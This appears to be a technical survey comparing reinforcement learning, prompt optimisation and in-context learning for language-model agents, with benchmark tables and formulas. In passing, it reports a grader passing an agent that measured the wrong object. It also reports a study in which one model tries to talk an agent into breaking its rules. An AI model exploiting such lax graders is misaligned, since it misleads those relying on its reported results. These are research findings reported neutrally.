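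A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information, one bit, when the success rate is 50%, so 24,000 of them carry at most 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, which is about one page of plain text. Partial credit raises the limit a little. If a WebShop request has four conditions and the agent buys the right kind of product, the reward has five possible values and carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits.

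The philosopher Toby Ord applied this argument to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start and perhaps 3 bits later. In RL, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets one bit, and Ord estimates that a long agent task could take a million tokens. Per unit of computing, RL on such tasks would provide roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining.

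*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, provides some indirect experimental support for the bound. The company trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run could teach the model at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA adapter, of rank 1, has about 3 million parameters for this model, so it should have plenty of room for everything RL can teach, and it did match full fine-tuning. In supervised training, where each token carries information, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind full fine-tuning.

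### Is a bit of reward worth more than a bit of text?

Ord points out that a model may learn less than this upper bound allows, and that some information is more useful than other information. For example, whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters for anything. He guesses that the shortage of information makes RL narrow, so a model can become very good at what it trains on without improving much elsewhere.

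*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, develops this into a reply. It notes that RL on language models often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which pretraining never does. It suggests this is because the few bits RL provides all concern success at the task, while pretraining provides far more bits, most of them about details of the text that are irrelevant to the task.

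The essay's best evidence is its claim that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts does worse than RL in practice, though it gives no data for this. Supervised training uses the same attempts as RL and gets a training signal from every token, so it should easily outperform RL if only the number of bits mattered. According to the essay, however, RL works only when the model already succeeds at a reasonable rate, because otherwise almost every attempt fails and the rewards carry very little information.

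This is a plausible explanation of why RL works at all, but it supports RL mainly in the comparison with pretraining. It gives little reason to prefer RL to prompt optimisation, because a compiler's error message or a list of the pages a search missed is also entirely about the task and contains many more bits than a pass or a fail.

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* makes this case with an example from drug discovery. A simulator scores how strongly a molecule binds to a target protein, and an RL method learns from that score. But software can also report that a weakly binding molecule lacks a basic amine, the chemical group that would attach it to the protein, and a language model can use that report to propose a better molecule. Feedback Descent, a method that works this way, needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulator runs than REINVENT, an RL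 method designed for molecules. The article argues that rewarding each step separately would not close the gap, because the RL method would still receive only numbers, without an explanation of what went wrong.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) applies the same idea to prompts. It works on programs that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. The program for HotpotQA, for example, searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds, writes a new search query and eventually answers the question. GEPA leaves the model's weights alone and edits the prompts as follows:

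1. It scores the starting prompts on a validation set, which has 300 questions for HotpotQA.
2. It picks one version of the program as a parent and one of that version's prompts to rewrite. The prompts take turns.
3. It runs the parent on three training tasks and collects the trace (what the model read and wrote), the score and some textual feedback.
4. A language model reads all this along with the current prompt, works out what caused the failures and writes a new prompt.
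5. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks. If the average score hasn't improved, it discards the new version. Otherwise it adds the version to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget of attempts, then returns the version with the best average validation score.

In the HotpotQA program, the starting prompt for the second search query was a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary. GEPA turned it into about a page of instructions for GPT-4.1 Mini. The new prompt includes instructions to look for pages the first search missed and to avoid paraphrasing the question. It also includes an example in which the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

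RL might eventually make such queries more likely, but the model would first have to produce them by chance and then be rewarded for them many times. GEPA can change the behaviour with one rewrite of the prompt, if the diagnosis is right and the model follows the instruction.

The choice of parent in step 2 also matters. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and the validation set has four tasks. Prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves tasks 1 and 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A solves both of those tasks and task 3 as well. It then picks A or B at random, weighted by the number of tasks on which each has the top score, so A has a 3/5 chance and B 2/5. An optimiser that always rewrote the best prompt so far would never develop B, even though only B solves task 4.

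Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. GEPA's way of choosing parents raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the four best prompts.

### GEPA against GRPO

The main comparison used Qwen3 8B on six tasks. HoVer is like HotpotQA, but the program searches Wikipedia to check a claim rather than answer a question. IFBench tests whether a model follows strict instructions, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, a trusted model gets help from an outside model without revealing the user's private information. AIME and LiveBench-Math are sets of maths problems.

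| Task | Untrained | GRPO, 24,000 attempts | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average lead of about six points comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer, where it led by 19.0 and 13.7 points. Its lead on the other four tasks averaged 0.7 points. HotpotQA and HoVer also use nearly the same program, so their results are closer to one independent piece of evidence than two.

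Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The AIME test has 30 problems with five attempts at each, so GRPO's six-point lead is nine attempts out of 150. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math equals about one question.

The difference in attempts is much clearer. GEPA used most of its attempts to score candidate prompts on the validation set. It learned from the traces and feedback of only 79 to 737 attempts per task before reaching its best performance. GRPO's 24,000 attempts were all for training and exclude the validation runs used to decide when to stop. Counting only training attempts, GEPA therefore needed 33 to 300 times fewer. These figures don't include GEPA's extra calls to the model that rewrites the prompts.

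### Where does GEPA's advantage come from?

GEPA had more information than GRPO, which received only the score. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant Wikipedia pages that the program had not yet found, which is close to giving it the answer key for the training questions. The feedback was less detailed on the other tasks. For PUPA, it was just the score split into two parts, one for answer quality and one for leaked private information.

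Detailed feedback explains only part of the result, because an older optimiser called MIPROv2 also did well on the search tasks. It tries combinations of instructions and worked examples and chooses among them mainly by their scores. With between 2,270 and 6,926 attempts per task, it scored 55.3 on HotpotQA and 47.3 on HoVer, well ahead of GRPO on both. But it did worse than the untrained program on both sets of maths problems, and its overall average of 47.8 was slightly below GRPO's.

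Feedback alone is also not enough. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the model, Agrawal and colleagues gave nearly the same feedback to two other prompt optimisers, TextGrad and Trace. TextGrad raised the average score by 6.1 points and Trace by 3.3, while GEPA raised it by 12.2.

A weak GRPO baseline could account for much of the rest. After 24,000 attempts, GRPO had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. In *AgentGym-RL*, RL doubled a similar-sized model's score in a search environment, though that model was older and started from a lower score. HotpotQA had only 150 training questions here, so GRPO made 160 attempts at each, and a larger set might have produced a bigger gain. Agrawal and colleagues explored the main training settings by hand and report accumulating gradients over 20 steps before each update. If the run's 500 steps are counted the same way, the weights changed only 25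 times.

GRPO trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter instead of the full model, but this probably made little difference. In Thinking Machines' tests, even rank 1 was enough for RL on maths problems, as long as the learning rate was right and the adapter covered all the layers, as it did here. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GRPO with full fine-tuning on a shorter version of HoVer with two searches, and found a similar gap. This rules out LoRA as the main cause of the gap on that task, but there is no such check for the other five.

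The tasks are a more serious limitation for anyone interested in agents. The search programs run a fixed sequence of steps, and the maths problems take a single call to the model. No task involves dozens of turns in an environment that reacts to each action. A model can usually identify which step went wrong in a short pipeline, but in a long web or coding task, the mistake that caused the failure may have happened forty turns earlier.

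### When one prompt is as good as another

GEPA's weaker results in maths may have a more general cause. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, tested GEPA again with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It raised the IFBench score from 35.0 to 39.1, but the AIME 2025 score barely changed, from 47.0 to 46.9.

They explain this by asking whether an optimiser can tell a good prompt from a bad one. Take $N$ prompts and give each of them $M$ attempts at the same question, where prompt $n$ has a true success rate of $p_n$. The expected variance of the measured success rates then has two parts, with the mean and the variance on the right taken over the $N$ prompts:

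$$V = \underbrace{\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) \frac{\operatorname{mean}[p_n(1-p_n)]}{M}}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_n)}_{\text{real differences between prompts}}$$

Making more attempts reduces the part of the measured difference between prompts that is due to chance, but it can't create differences between prompts that perform alike. If one prompt succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, the difference reaches twice its standard error after about 50 attempts with each. If the rates are 54% and 50%, it takes about 1,250 attempts with each.

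On IFBench, the real differences between prompts were much larger than the variation due to chance, while on AIME they were smaller than it. Adding more AIME questions made the real differences even harder to distinguish from chance, because different questions favoured different prompts and the differences tended to cancel out in the average. IFBench questions mostly favoured the same prompts. This would also explain why GEPA did so well on HotpotQA, where one piece of advice (search for what is still missing) applies to nearly every question.

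Gao and colleagues then trained a model to write prompts, using RL with the accuracy of a separate frozen model as the reward. This brought no improvement on the full set of 30 AIME 2024 questions, so they picked small sets of questions where the choice of prompt mattered most.

| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 47.0 | 35.0 |
| GEPA | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| Trained prompt writer, all questions | 47.2 | 39.5 |
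| Trained prompt writer, selected questions | 54.0 (2 questions) | 37.4 (16 questions) |

A prompt optimised on only two questions raised the score by seven points, and it also raised the score on AIME 2026 from 54.4 to 62.2. It instructed the model to write out all its thoughts, including doubts and dead ends. GEPA's prompt included advice about one particular kind of geometry problem, apparently memorised from the training questions.

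The result is fragile, though. Another highly ranked pair of questions gave 50.1, one single question lowered the score to 45.0, and a smaller model gained at most 1.4 points. Finding the right questions also takes many attempts. The variance analysis for AIME compared 16 prompts on 30 questions with 128 attempts for each combination, or 61,440 in total, more than twice GRPO's budget in the GEPA experiments.

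### Using RL to write prompts

Other researchers have used RL to train the model that writes the prompts, while the model that does the task stays frozen. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter model ten records of a frozen model's answers, each marked right or wrong. It had to write a prompt that would correct the mistakes, and its reward was the frozen model's accuracy with that prompt.

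They trained one prompt writer for each of three benchmarks. On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, the frozen model scored 51.6% with the trained writer's prompts, compared with 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol. The trained writers also beat GEPA on Enigmata and on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. On PlanBench, where the task is to plan how to stack blocks, the trained writer reached 46.6%, behind GEPA at 50.8% and TextGrad at 51.5%. GEPA had the advantage of using GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite prompts and a validation set to choose the best one.

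Like other RL, this approach needs many attempts. Training involved writing 12,800 prompts, and testing each on ten questions takes about 128,000 answers from the frozen model. Once trained, the prompt writer needs only ten records to produce a new prompt, so the training could be worthwhile for someone who has to write many prompts for similar tasks. Singhal and colleagues also ran into the problem that Gao and colleagues describe. On many questions, the frozen model succeeded or failed regardless of the prompt. The prompt writer could learn nothing from these questions, and removing them shrank some of the training sets by up to half.

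RL can also save attempts by reusing old ones. GRPO normally learns from each batch of attempts and then discards it, because the model that produced the batch has changed. *GFLOWPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a prompt writer with a method that can keep learning from prompts it scored earlier. Its prompts averaged 78.7% accuracy over six text-classification tasks, compared with 75.2% for GEPA and 76.0% for a prompt writer trained with GRPO. These tasks need only a one-word answer, such as whether a review is positive, so they are even less like agent work than GEPA's tasks.

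### Prompt optimisation for interactive agents

*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on tasks with many turns. The agent, GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning mode turned off, played ALFWorld, edited spreadsheets, and handled simulated customers of a shop and a phone company. The paper compared GEPA with a simpler method, in which a coding agent gets a folder of recorded attempts and a short request to write better instructions. The coding agent never runs the task or tests what it has written.

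Both methods learned from the same 35 to 50 training tasks in each environment. The scores are success rates in percent on new tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Environment | Original prompt | GEPA | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 56.7 | 74.0 | 83.3 |
| Shop customers | 32.5 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Phone customers | 19.2 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 60.7 | 51.3 |
| Average gain | – | 10.9 | 16.6 |

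So prompt optimisation can work on long interactive tasks with very few attempts. Fifty attempts would make only six GRPO groups of eight, far too few to train an agent. With the new instructions, GPT-5.4-mini solved a larger share of ALFWorld games than the 71.3% it solved with its reasoning mode turned on.

GEPA's failure with the phone customers shows a weakness of learning from three attempts at a time. In 16 of 50 recorded attempts, the agent made up the details it used to look up a customer. The coding agent wrote a program to count such errors and wrote its top rule about this one. In some cases the customer also had an unpaid bill, but the agent never took a payment in any recorded attempt. An omission like this is hard to notice in a few transcripts because nothing in them looks wrong. GEPA's instructions didn't address either problem.

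The comparison somewhat disadvantages GEPA. It had only 120 attempts, compared with thousands in the original experiments, and it had to use the same tasks for learning and validation. With a separate validation set, its score improved to 46.7% with the shop customers, ahead of the coding agent, but was still only 15.8% with the phone customers. Each test used just 40 or 50 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

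Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the instructions in both methods, and it is probably a stronger model than the agent that followed them. Its training data may also have included material about ALFWorld, which has been public since 2020. Some of the improvement could come from Sonnet 5's prior training, and Singh and colleagues did not test a weaker model in its place. They also didn't train the agent's weights, so their results can't show whether RL with a larger budget would have outperformed the rewritten prompts. Mirtaheri and colleagues do compare learning in the weights with learning in context, using the same streams of agent tasks for both.

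## With the same model and the same tasks, is it better to learn in context or in the weights?

In November 2026 Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California San Diego, compared learning in context with learning in the weights on a single 9-billion-parameter model, and learning in context worked better. Without any adaptation, the agent solved 28.8% of its tasks. Training the weights with GRPO raised this to 37.0%, while replaying past attempts in the context raised it to between 43.5% and 49.4%, depending on which attempts the agent kept. Doing both gave the best result, 51.6%. But the tasks came in short, closely related streams, which favour a method that learns fast. In studies with other kinds of task, the better method has varied.

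### One model and four streams of tasks

The agent was Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode turned off. It worked through 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 SWE-bench Verified issues from one code repository, the Python library xarray
- 21 AppWorld tasks that mainly involve the file system
- 22 ScienceWorld tasks about measuring a temperature or a melting point
- 44 tasks from BIRD-Critic, a benchmark in which the agent repairs faulty database queries, all on one financial database

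The agent worked through the tasks in each environment one at a time, in five different random orders. It made 16 attempts at each task in parallel, and its score was the share that succeeded. It learned from those attempts only after they were scored. It then made at least 16 more unscored attempts at the same task to gain further experience before moving on. Any improvement in the score must therefore come from earlier tasks. The agent learned only from its own attempts and from feedback such as the number of tests passed, and it never saw a reference solution.

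Each of the four versions of in-context learning stored either the best attempt from every round, even a failed one, or only successes, with at most one per task. When the context was full, each version either dropped the oldest attempts or added no more. GRPO trained a LoRA adapter, updating its weights eight times per task and keeping it from one task to the next. Both methods had 32 attempts per task to learn from.

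### How self-distillation works

The third method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), also changes the weights, but it can learn from text as well as from a reward. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. A model can often recognise its mistake once it has seen the feedback, and SDPO relies on this.

The model first attempts a task $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message. The same model then reads the feedback and goes back over its original attempt, working out how probable each token would have been if it had known $f$ from the start. It writes nothing new at this stage. For a possible token $y$ at position $t$, the advantage is

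$$A_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything the model had written up to that point. Training makes a token more likely if hindsight favours it and less likely if hindsight counts against it, so that the model learns to act without the feedback as it would have acted with it.

In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and received the feedback "Don't include n." If the model gave the "+" a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after, that token's advantage is $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same negative advantage.

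On a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. But SDPO depends on a model that can make good use of feedback. Hübotter and colleagues found that it did worse than GRPO with the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Which method did best?

The table gives mean success rates in percent over the five task orders. The last two rows combine training with the best version of in-context learning.

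| Method | Code repository | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context: drop oldest, store failures too | 39.4 | 66.9 | 50.3 | 28.5 | 46.3 |
| Context: drop oldest, successes only | 35.1 | 77.9 | 46.1 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| Context: stop when full, store failures too | 35.6 | 62.6 | 48.0 | 27.9 | 43.5 |
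| Context: stop when full, successes only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Same, with SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Same, with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

In the first three environments, every version of in-context learning beat GRPO, although in AppWorld the lead was sometimes only about a point. On the database, they were practically level, with GRPO at 33.1% and the best in-context version at 32.7%. This was the longest stream, which gave GRPO more attempts to learn from. It was also the environment where stored attempts helped least, so the length of the stream may not fully explain why GRPO caught up.

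GRPO trained on far less data than usual. It had trained on about 350 attempts halfway through a 22-task stream and about 700 halfway through the database stream, while the GRPO runs in the GEPA experiments used 24,000. The score also averages over the whole stream, so a method that starts slowly does badly even if it catches up later. The comparison therefore shows which method learns faster from a few hundred attempts, but not which would be ahead after tens of thousands.

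Two features of the tasks probably helped in-context learning. The 21 AppWorld tasks are seven tasks in three variants each, so whatever the order, the agent has already seen another variant of 14 of them by the time it attempts them. The turn limits were also tight. Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed 40 turns for the code repository, although the default was 250. Stored attempts greatly reduced timeouts in all four environments. With a looser limit, an agent that had to explore the repository afresh might have finished more often, and the gap might have been smaller.

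Adding GRPO to in-context learning raised the mean score in all four versions. The weakest version gained the most, rising from 43.5% to 49.8% and improving in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. But an agent could reach 49.4% without any training by storing only its successes. The other three versions gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points and improved in 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations. Those gains are less certain, because a fair coin lands heads at least 14 times out of 20 about 6% of the time.

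Two longer streams gave similar results, though each was run in only one task order. GRPO added 6.4 points to in-context learning on 32 issues from another Python library, scikit-learn, and 4.3 points on 64 tasks from a toxicology database.

### Why did self-distillation do badly here?

SDPO alone lowered the mean score, almost entirely because of AppWorld, where the score fell from 57.7% to 44.8%. This is surprising given its success on programming problems and its 48 attempts per task, compared with GRPO's 32. But SDPO made only three weight updates per task, compared with GRPO's eight, so the comparison was uneven.

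The kind of hindsight may also matter. When another attempt at the same task had succeeded, the model received that attempt as hindsight. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports that training with this kind of hindsight can make a multi-turn agent perform worse than its base model. A model that sees a complete solution favours the solution's action at that point, even if the agent's own situation calls for a different one. *Skill-SD* (2026) notes that an AppWorld task can have several valid solutions with different sequences of calls, so training towards one of them restricts what the agent explores. *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found self-distillation unstable in multi-turn training.

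*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a related problem in maths. A model that already has the answer doesn't need to express doubt, and training on its judgements can suppress expressions of uncertainty that were useful for reasoning. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation for their results, that an agent might similarly learn to skip exploration it still needs, but they did not test this.

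### How much experience fits in the context?

The stored attempts could take up at most 75,776 tokens, and a single attempt could be up to 24,576 tokens long, so only three attempts of the maximum length would fit. The next table shows the average number of different earlier tasks still in the context when the agent reached the last task, for the versions with frozen weights that also store failures.

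| Environment | Earlier tasks | Still in context, dropping the oldest | Still in context, stopping when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 21 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| AppWorld | 20 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 21 | 18.6 | 16.4 |
| Database | 43 | 18.8 | 15.4 |

In the code repository, the agent could keep only a small part of its experience in context. Attempts from about three tasks still raised the share of tasks it solved from 13.4% to 35.6%. Constantly replacing old attempts with new ones raised this only to 39.4%. Most of the benefit probably came from learning a general routine for working in the repository, which a few examples are enough to show.

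Results also depended on which attempts the agent stored. In AppWorld, the agent scored about 78% when it stored only successes, compared with 63% to 67% when it also stored failures. In the code repository, where the agent rarely succeeded at first, storing failures too worked slightly better.

An agent can fit more experience into its context by condensing it into a short set of instructions, but new instructions can then displace old ones. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to adapt a prompt for Qwen3-8B to three unrelated subjects in turn. Accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40% while GEPA was adapting the prompt to them, then fell almost to its original level when GEPA moved on to biology without keeping any financial questions to test new prompts on.

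### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

The transcripts from the four environments show how agents used their stored attempts. AppWorld agents normally read an app's documentation before using it, but with stored attempts in context, these lookups fell almost to zero over the stream. Agents also read less of the code repository and spent less time looking around the laboratory. In one laboratory task, the agent had to measure a substance and put it in the right box. With stored attempts, it looked around an average of 1.9 times per attempt and succeeded in all 16. After GRPO alone, it looked around an average of 5.1 times and succeeded in 5.

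Agents also began to skip checks that the new task still required. On the database, they increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. One AppWorld task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally with three roommates, or $29.75 each. In one attempt, an agent with stored experience found the bill and the three roommates, requested $31.25 from each, and submitted without checking the amount. An agent with both stored experience and GRPO training divided 119 by 4, sent the requests, and read them back before submitting. It passed all 16 attempts at this task, compared with 10 for the agent with only stored experience.

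This happened in other environments too. With GRPO added, agents still made few lookups, but they resumed querying the database before submitting. After editing code, they more often reran a test they had run before the edit. One reason may be that all 16 attempts in a GRPO group have the same stored examples in context. If the attempts that include a check succeed more often, training makes checking more likely, whatever the stored examples show.

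Mirtaheri and colleagues never forced agents to check or prevented them from checking, so the checks may not have caused the higher scores. In one database task, agents with stored attempts and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and passed only 2, while agents with stored attempts and SDPO ran no queries and passed 6. The grader can also pass an agent that takes a careless shortcut. In a task about the melting point of chocolate, an agent measured the temperature of a hot pot instead and still passed, because any reading above −10 °C led to the same box.

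### When do the weights do better?

Weight updates may be better suited to tasks with nothing to look up. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a set of complex rules to follow while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them, changing its approach as the agent improved. The agent went through 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20, with one attempt per scenario. GRPO needs a group of attempts at each scenario, so they used SDPO, PPO and REINFORCE++, which are RL methods that can learn from a single attempt.

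| Method | Success on blocks not yet seen (%) | Success on all blocks at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2 |
| In context | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 75.2 |

The final scores include scenarios the agent had already trained on, so the middle column is closer to the test that Mirtaheri and colleagues used. Weight updates did better there too, SDPO by a wide margin. Fallah and colleagues tested only one form of in-context learning, and better-chosen examples might have helped it. But a transcript of an old attack is probably less useful against an attacker who keeps changing tactics than a map of a code repository is for fixing the next bug. Fallah and colleagues also reused each attempt in many weight updates, up to 50 for SDPO, which got more out of a small amount of experience.

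The better method can also depend on what limits the agent. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared weight updates with changes to the harness, the code around the model that contains its prompts, runs its tools and determines when an attempt ends. A coding agent read records of past attempts and proposed new versions of the harness. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning updated the weights.

In a search environment, changing only the harness matched the best accuracy reached by training the weights, and it took less than 6% as many attempts. The 2-billion-parameter model had been missing relevant documents, and the new harness processed its queries and controlled which documents the search returned. The share of attempts that found a document containing the answer rose from 27% to 61%.

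In maths, the same model scored only 0.42% with a better harness, compared with 15.42% with weight training. Its answers were so long that 96% of them hit the length limit. Instructions and limits in the harness did not fix this, but training the model on its shorter, successful answers reduced the share to 31%. A harness can supply information that the model would otherwise never receive, but correcting a persistent habit may require changing the weights.

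Harrington and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B could learn facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia without losing facts that had stayed the same. The model learned the most new facts with GEPA but got worse at answering questions about unchanged ones, while with GRPO it learned fewer new facts and its other answers suffered less. On predicting stock movements from company reports, where the reward is mostly noise, both methods made the model worse at predicting future years.

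The agent experiment used a Gmail-like web app, where each task built on the results of the previous one. A written playbook of lessons from past attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised training on a stronger agent's attempts raised an 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40.0%. The two methods were tested on different models and neither used RL, so these results don't help to choose between prompting and RL.

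### Training prompts and weights together

Training can also alternate between improving an agent's prompts and updating its weights with RL. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) call this Fast-Slow Training in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, where the prompts are the part that learns fast. GEPA first produces up to eight prompts suited to the current model. RL then runs for six steps, with the attempts at each problem divided equally among the prompts. GEPA then updates the prompts for the changed model, and the cycle repeats.

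They tested Qwen3-8B on two main tasks. CodeIO asks what a piece of code will output, and HoVer-hard is a fact-checking task like HoVer.

| Method | CodeIO (%) | HoVer-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| RL alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then RL | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| GEPA and RL in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

RL beat GEPA on both tasks, the reverse of most results in the original GEPA experiments. One likely reason is that RL had far more data. The CodeIO scores are from step 1,100, after about 280,000 attempts (256 per step). With that much training, a good starting prompt made no difference, because RL eventually learned what the prompt contained.

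Alternating still helped after all this training, and it matched RL's best score in a third as many steps on both tasks. GEPA's own attempts raised the number of attempts per step by nearly half, but the total was still 51% lower. However, each CodeIO step took about twice as long.

The benefit seems to come from prompts and weights adapting to each other. On HoVer-hard, the jointly trained model solved 21.2% of problems with its own prompt, but only 17.9% with a prompt that GEPA had written for the untrained model. Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed each component in turn from an agent that had learned with both stored attempts and GRPO. The full agent solved 43.8% of code-repository tasks it had already seen, compared with 32.1% without the stored attempts and 23.6% with the stored attempts but its original weights.

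Kim and colleagues also found that alternating between updating the weights and the harness worked better than finishing one before starting the other, scoring 48.3% against 43.0% in search and 24.8% against 15.6% in maths. The alternating results are somewhat optimistic because the best point of those runs was picked by its test score. *JoMoHa* (2026) uses RL to train both the model that does the task and a second model that writes the harness. Training both reached 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for training only the task model and 80.5% for training only the harness writer.

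Joint training can also make it easier for a model to learn a new task later. After RL on maths, a model's accuracy on HoVer-hard stayed near zero through 400 further steps of RL. A model trained on maths with Fast-Slow Training learned HoVer-hard about as well as one with no maths training. Tiwari and colleagues link this to smaller changes in the weights, since the prompts hold some of what the model has learned.

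Prompts can also help RL get started. In an artificial task, the model had to find a path through a network of numbered points, and at first it almost never succeeded. RL alone made no visible progress for about 250 steps. With GEPA added, the reward began to rise after about 50 steps, because the improved prompts produced the first few successes for RL to learn from. GEPA improved the prompts using feedback that showed where each failed path had gone wrong.

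## Why does RL fail on a model that rarely succeeds?

When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the agent learns nothing from the reward, and a weak agent fails every attempt in most of its groups. It can still learn if it occasionally succeeds, and a developer can estimate in advance how many attempts it will need to get a success.

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the pass@k formula gives the chance that a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one success:

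$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

The table applies this to groups of eight. The last two columns show what an agent would need, on average, to collect 35 groups with at least one success. That was roughly the break-even point in a recent experiment with very small models.

| Success rate $p$ | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups needed for 35 | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 61 | about 490 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 453 | about 3,600 |
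| 0.001 | 0.8% | 4,390 | about 35,000 |

When $p$ is small, the formula is close to $Np$, so an agent that succeeds a tenth as often needs about ten times as many attempts. By this measure, GRPO's 24,000 attempts in the GEPA experiments would be enough at a success rate of 1% but not at 0.1%.

Long tasks make low success rates more likely. Suppose a task takes 30 turns and any wrong action ruins it. An agent that acts correctly 90% of the time at each turn completes $0.9^{30} \approx 4.2\%$ of its attempts, and needs about 960 attempts to collect 35 successful groups. At 80% per turn, it completes 0.12% and needs about 28,000 attempts. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the drop is usually less steep.

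An average success rate can also be misleading. An agent that solves every task 1% of the time gets a success in 7.7% of its groups. Another agent might solve 2% of the tasks half the time and never solve the rest. Its average is also 1%, but only 2% of its groups contain a success. It therefore needs about 14,000 attempts instead of 3,600, and everything it learns comes from the same few tasks.

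### A key, a hammer and a locked chest

The figure of 35 comes from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), which uses a world of text puzzles built so that the right decision is always known. An obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and a key and a hammer lie next to it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, and then only the hammer works. A failed key produces the word "nothing" whether or not the lock has changed, so one failure could just be bad luck.

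By Bayes' rule, the probability $q$ that the lock has changed rises from 5% to 21% after one failure and to 57% after two. If the agent has one try left, the hammer works with probability $q$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-q)$. The hammer is more likely to work once $q$ passes 44%, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch, each on nine million games played by a script. This let them control how often a model saw the switch made at the right time. The rate ranged from one in 23 decisions after two failures to one in 23,000. They then trained the models further with GRPO, normally for 102,400 attempts, on nine rules like the one about the chest.

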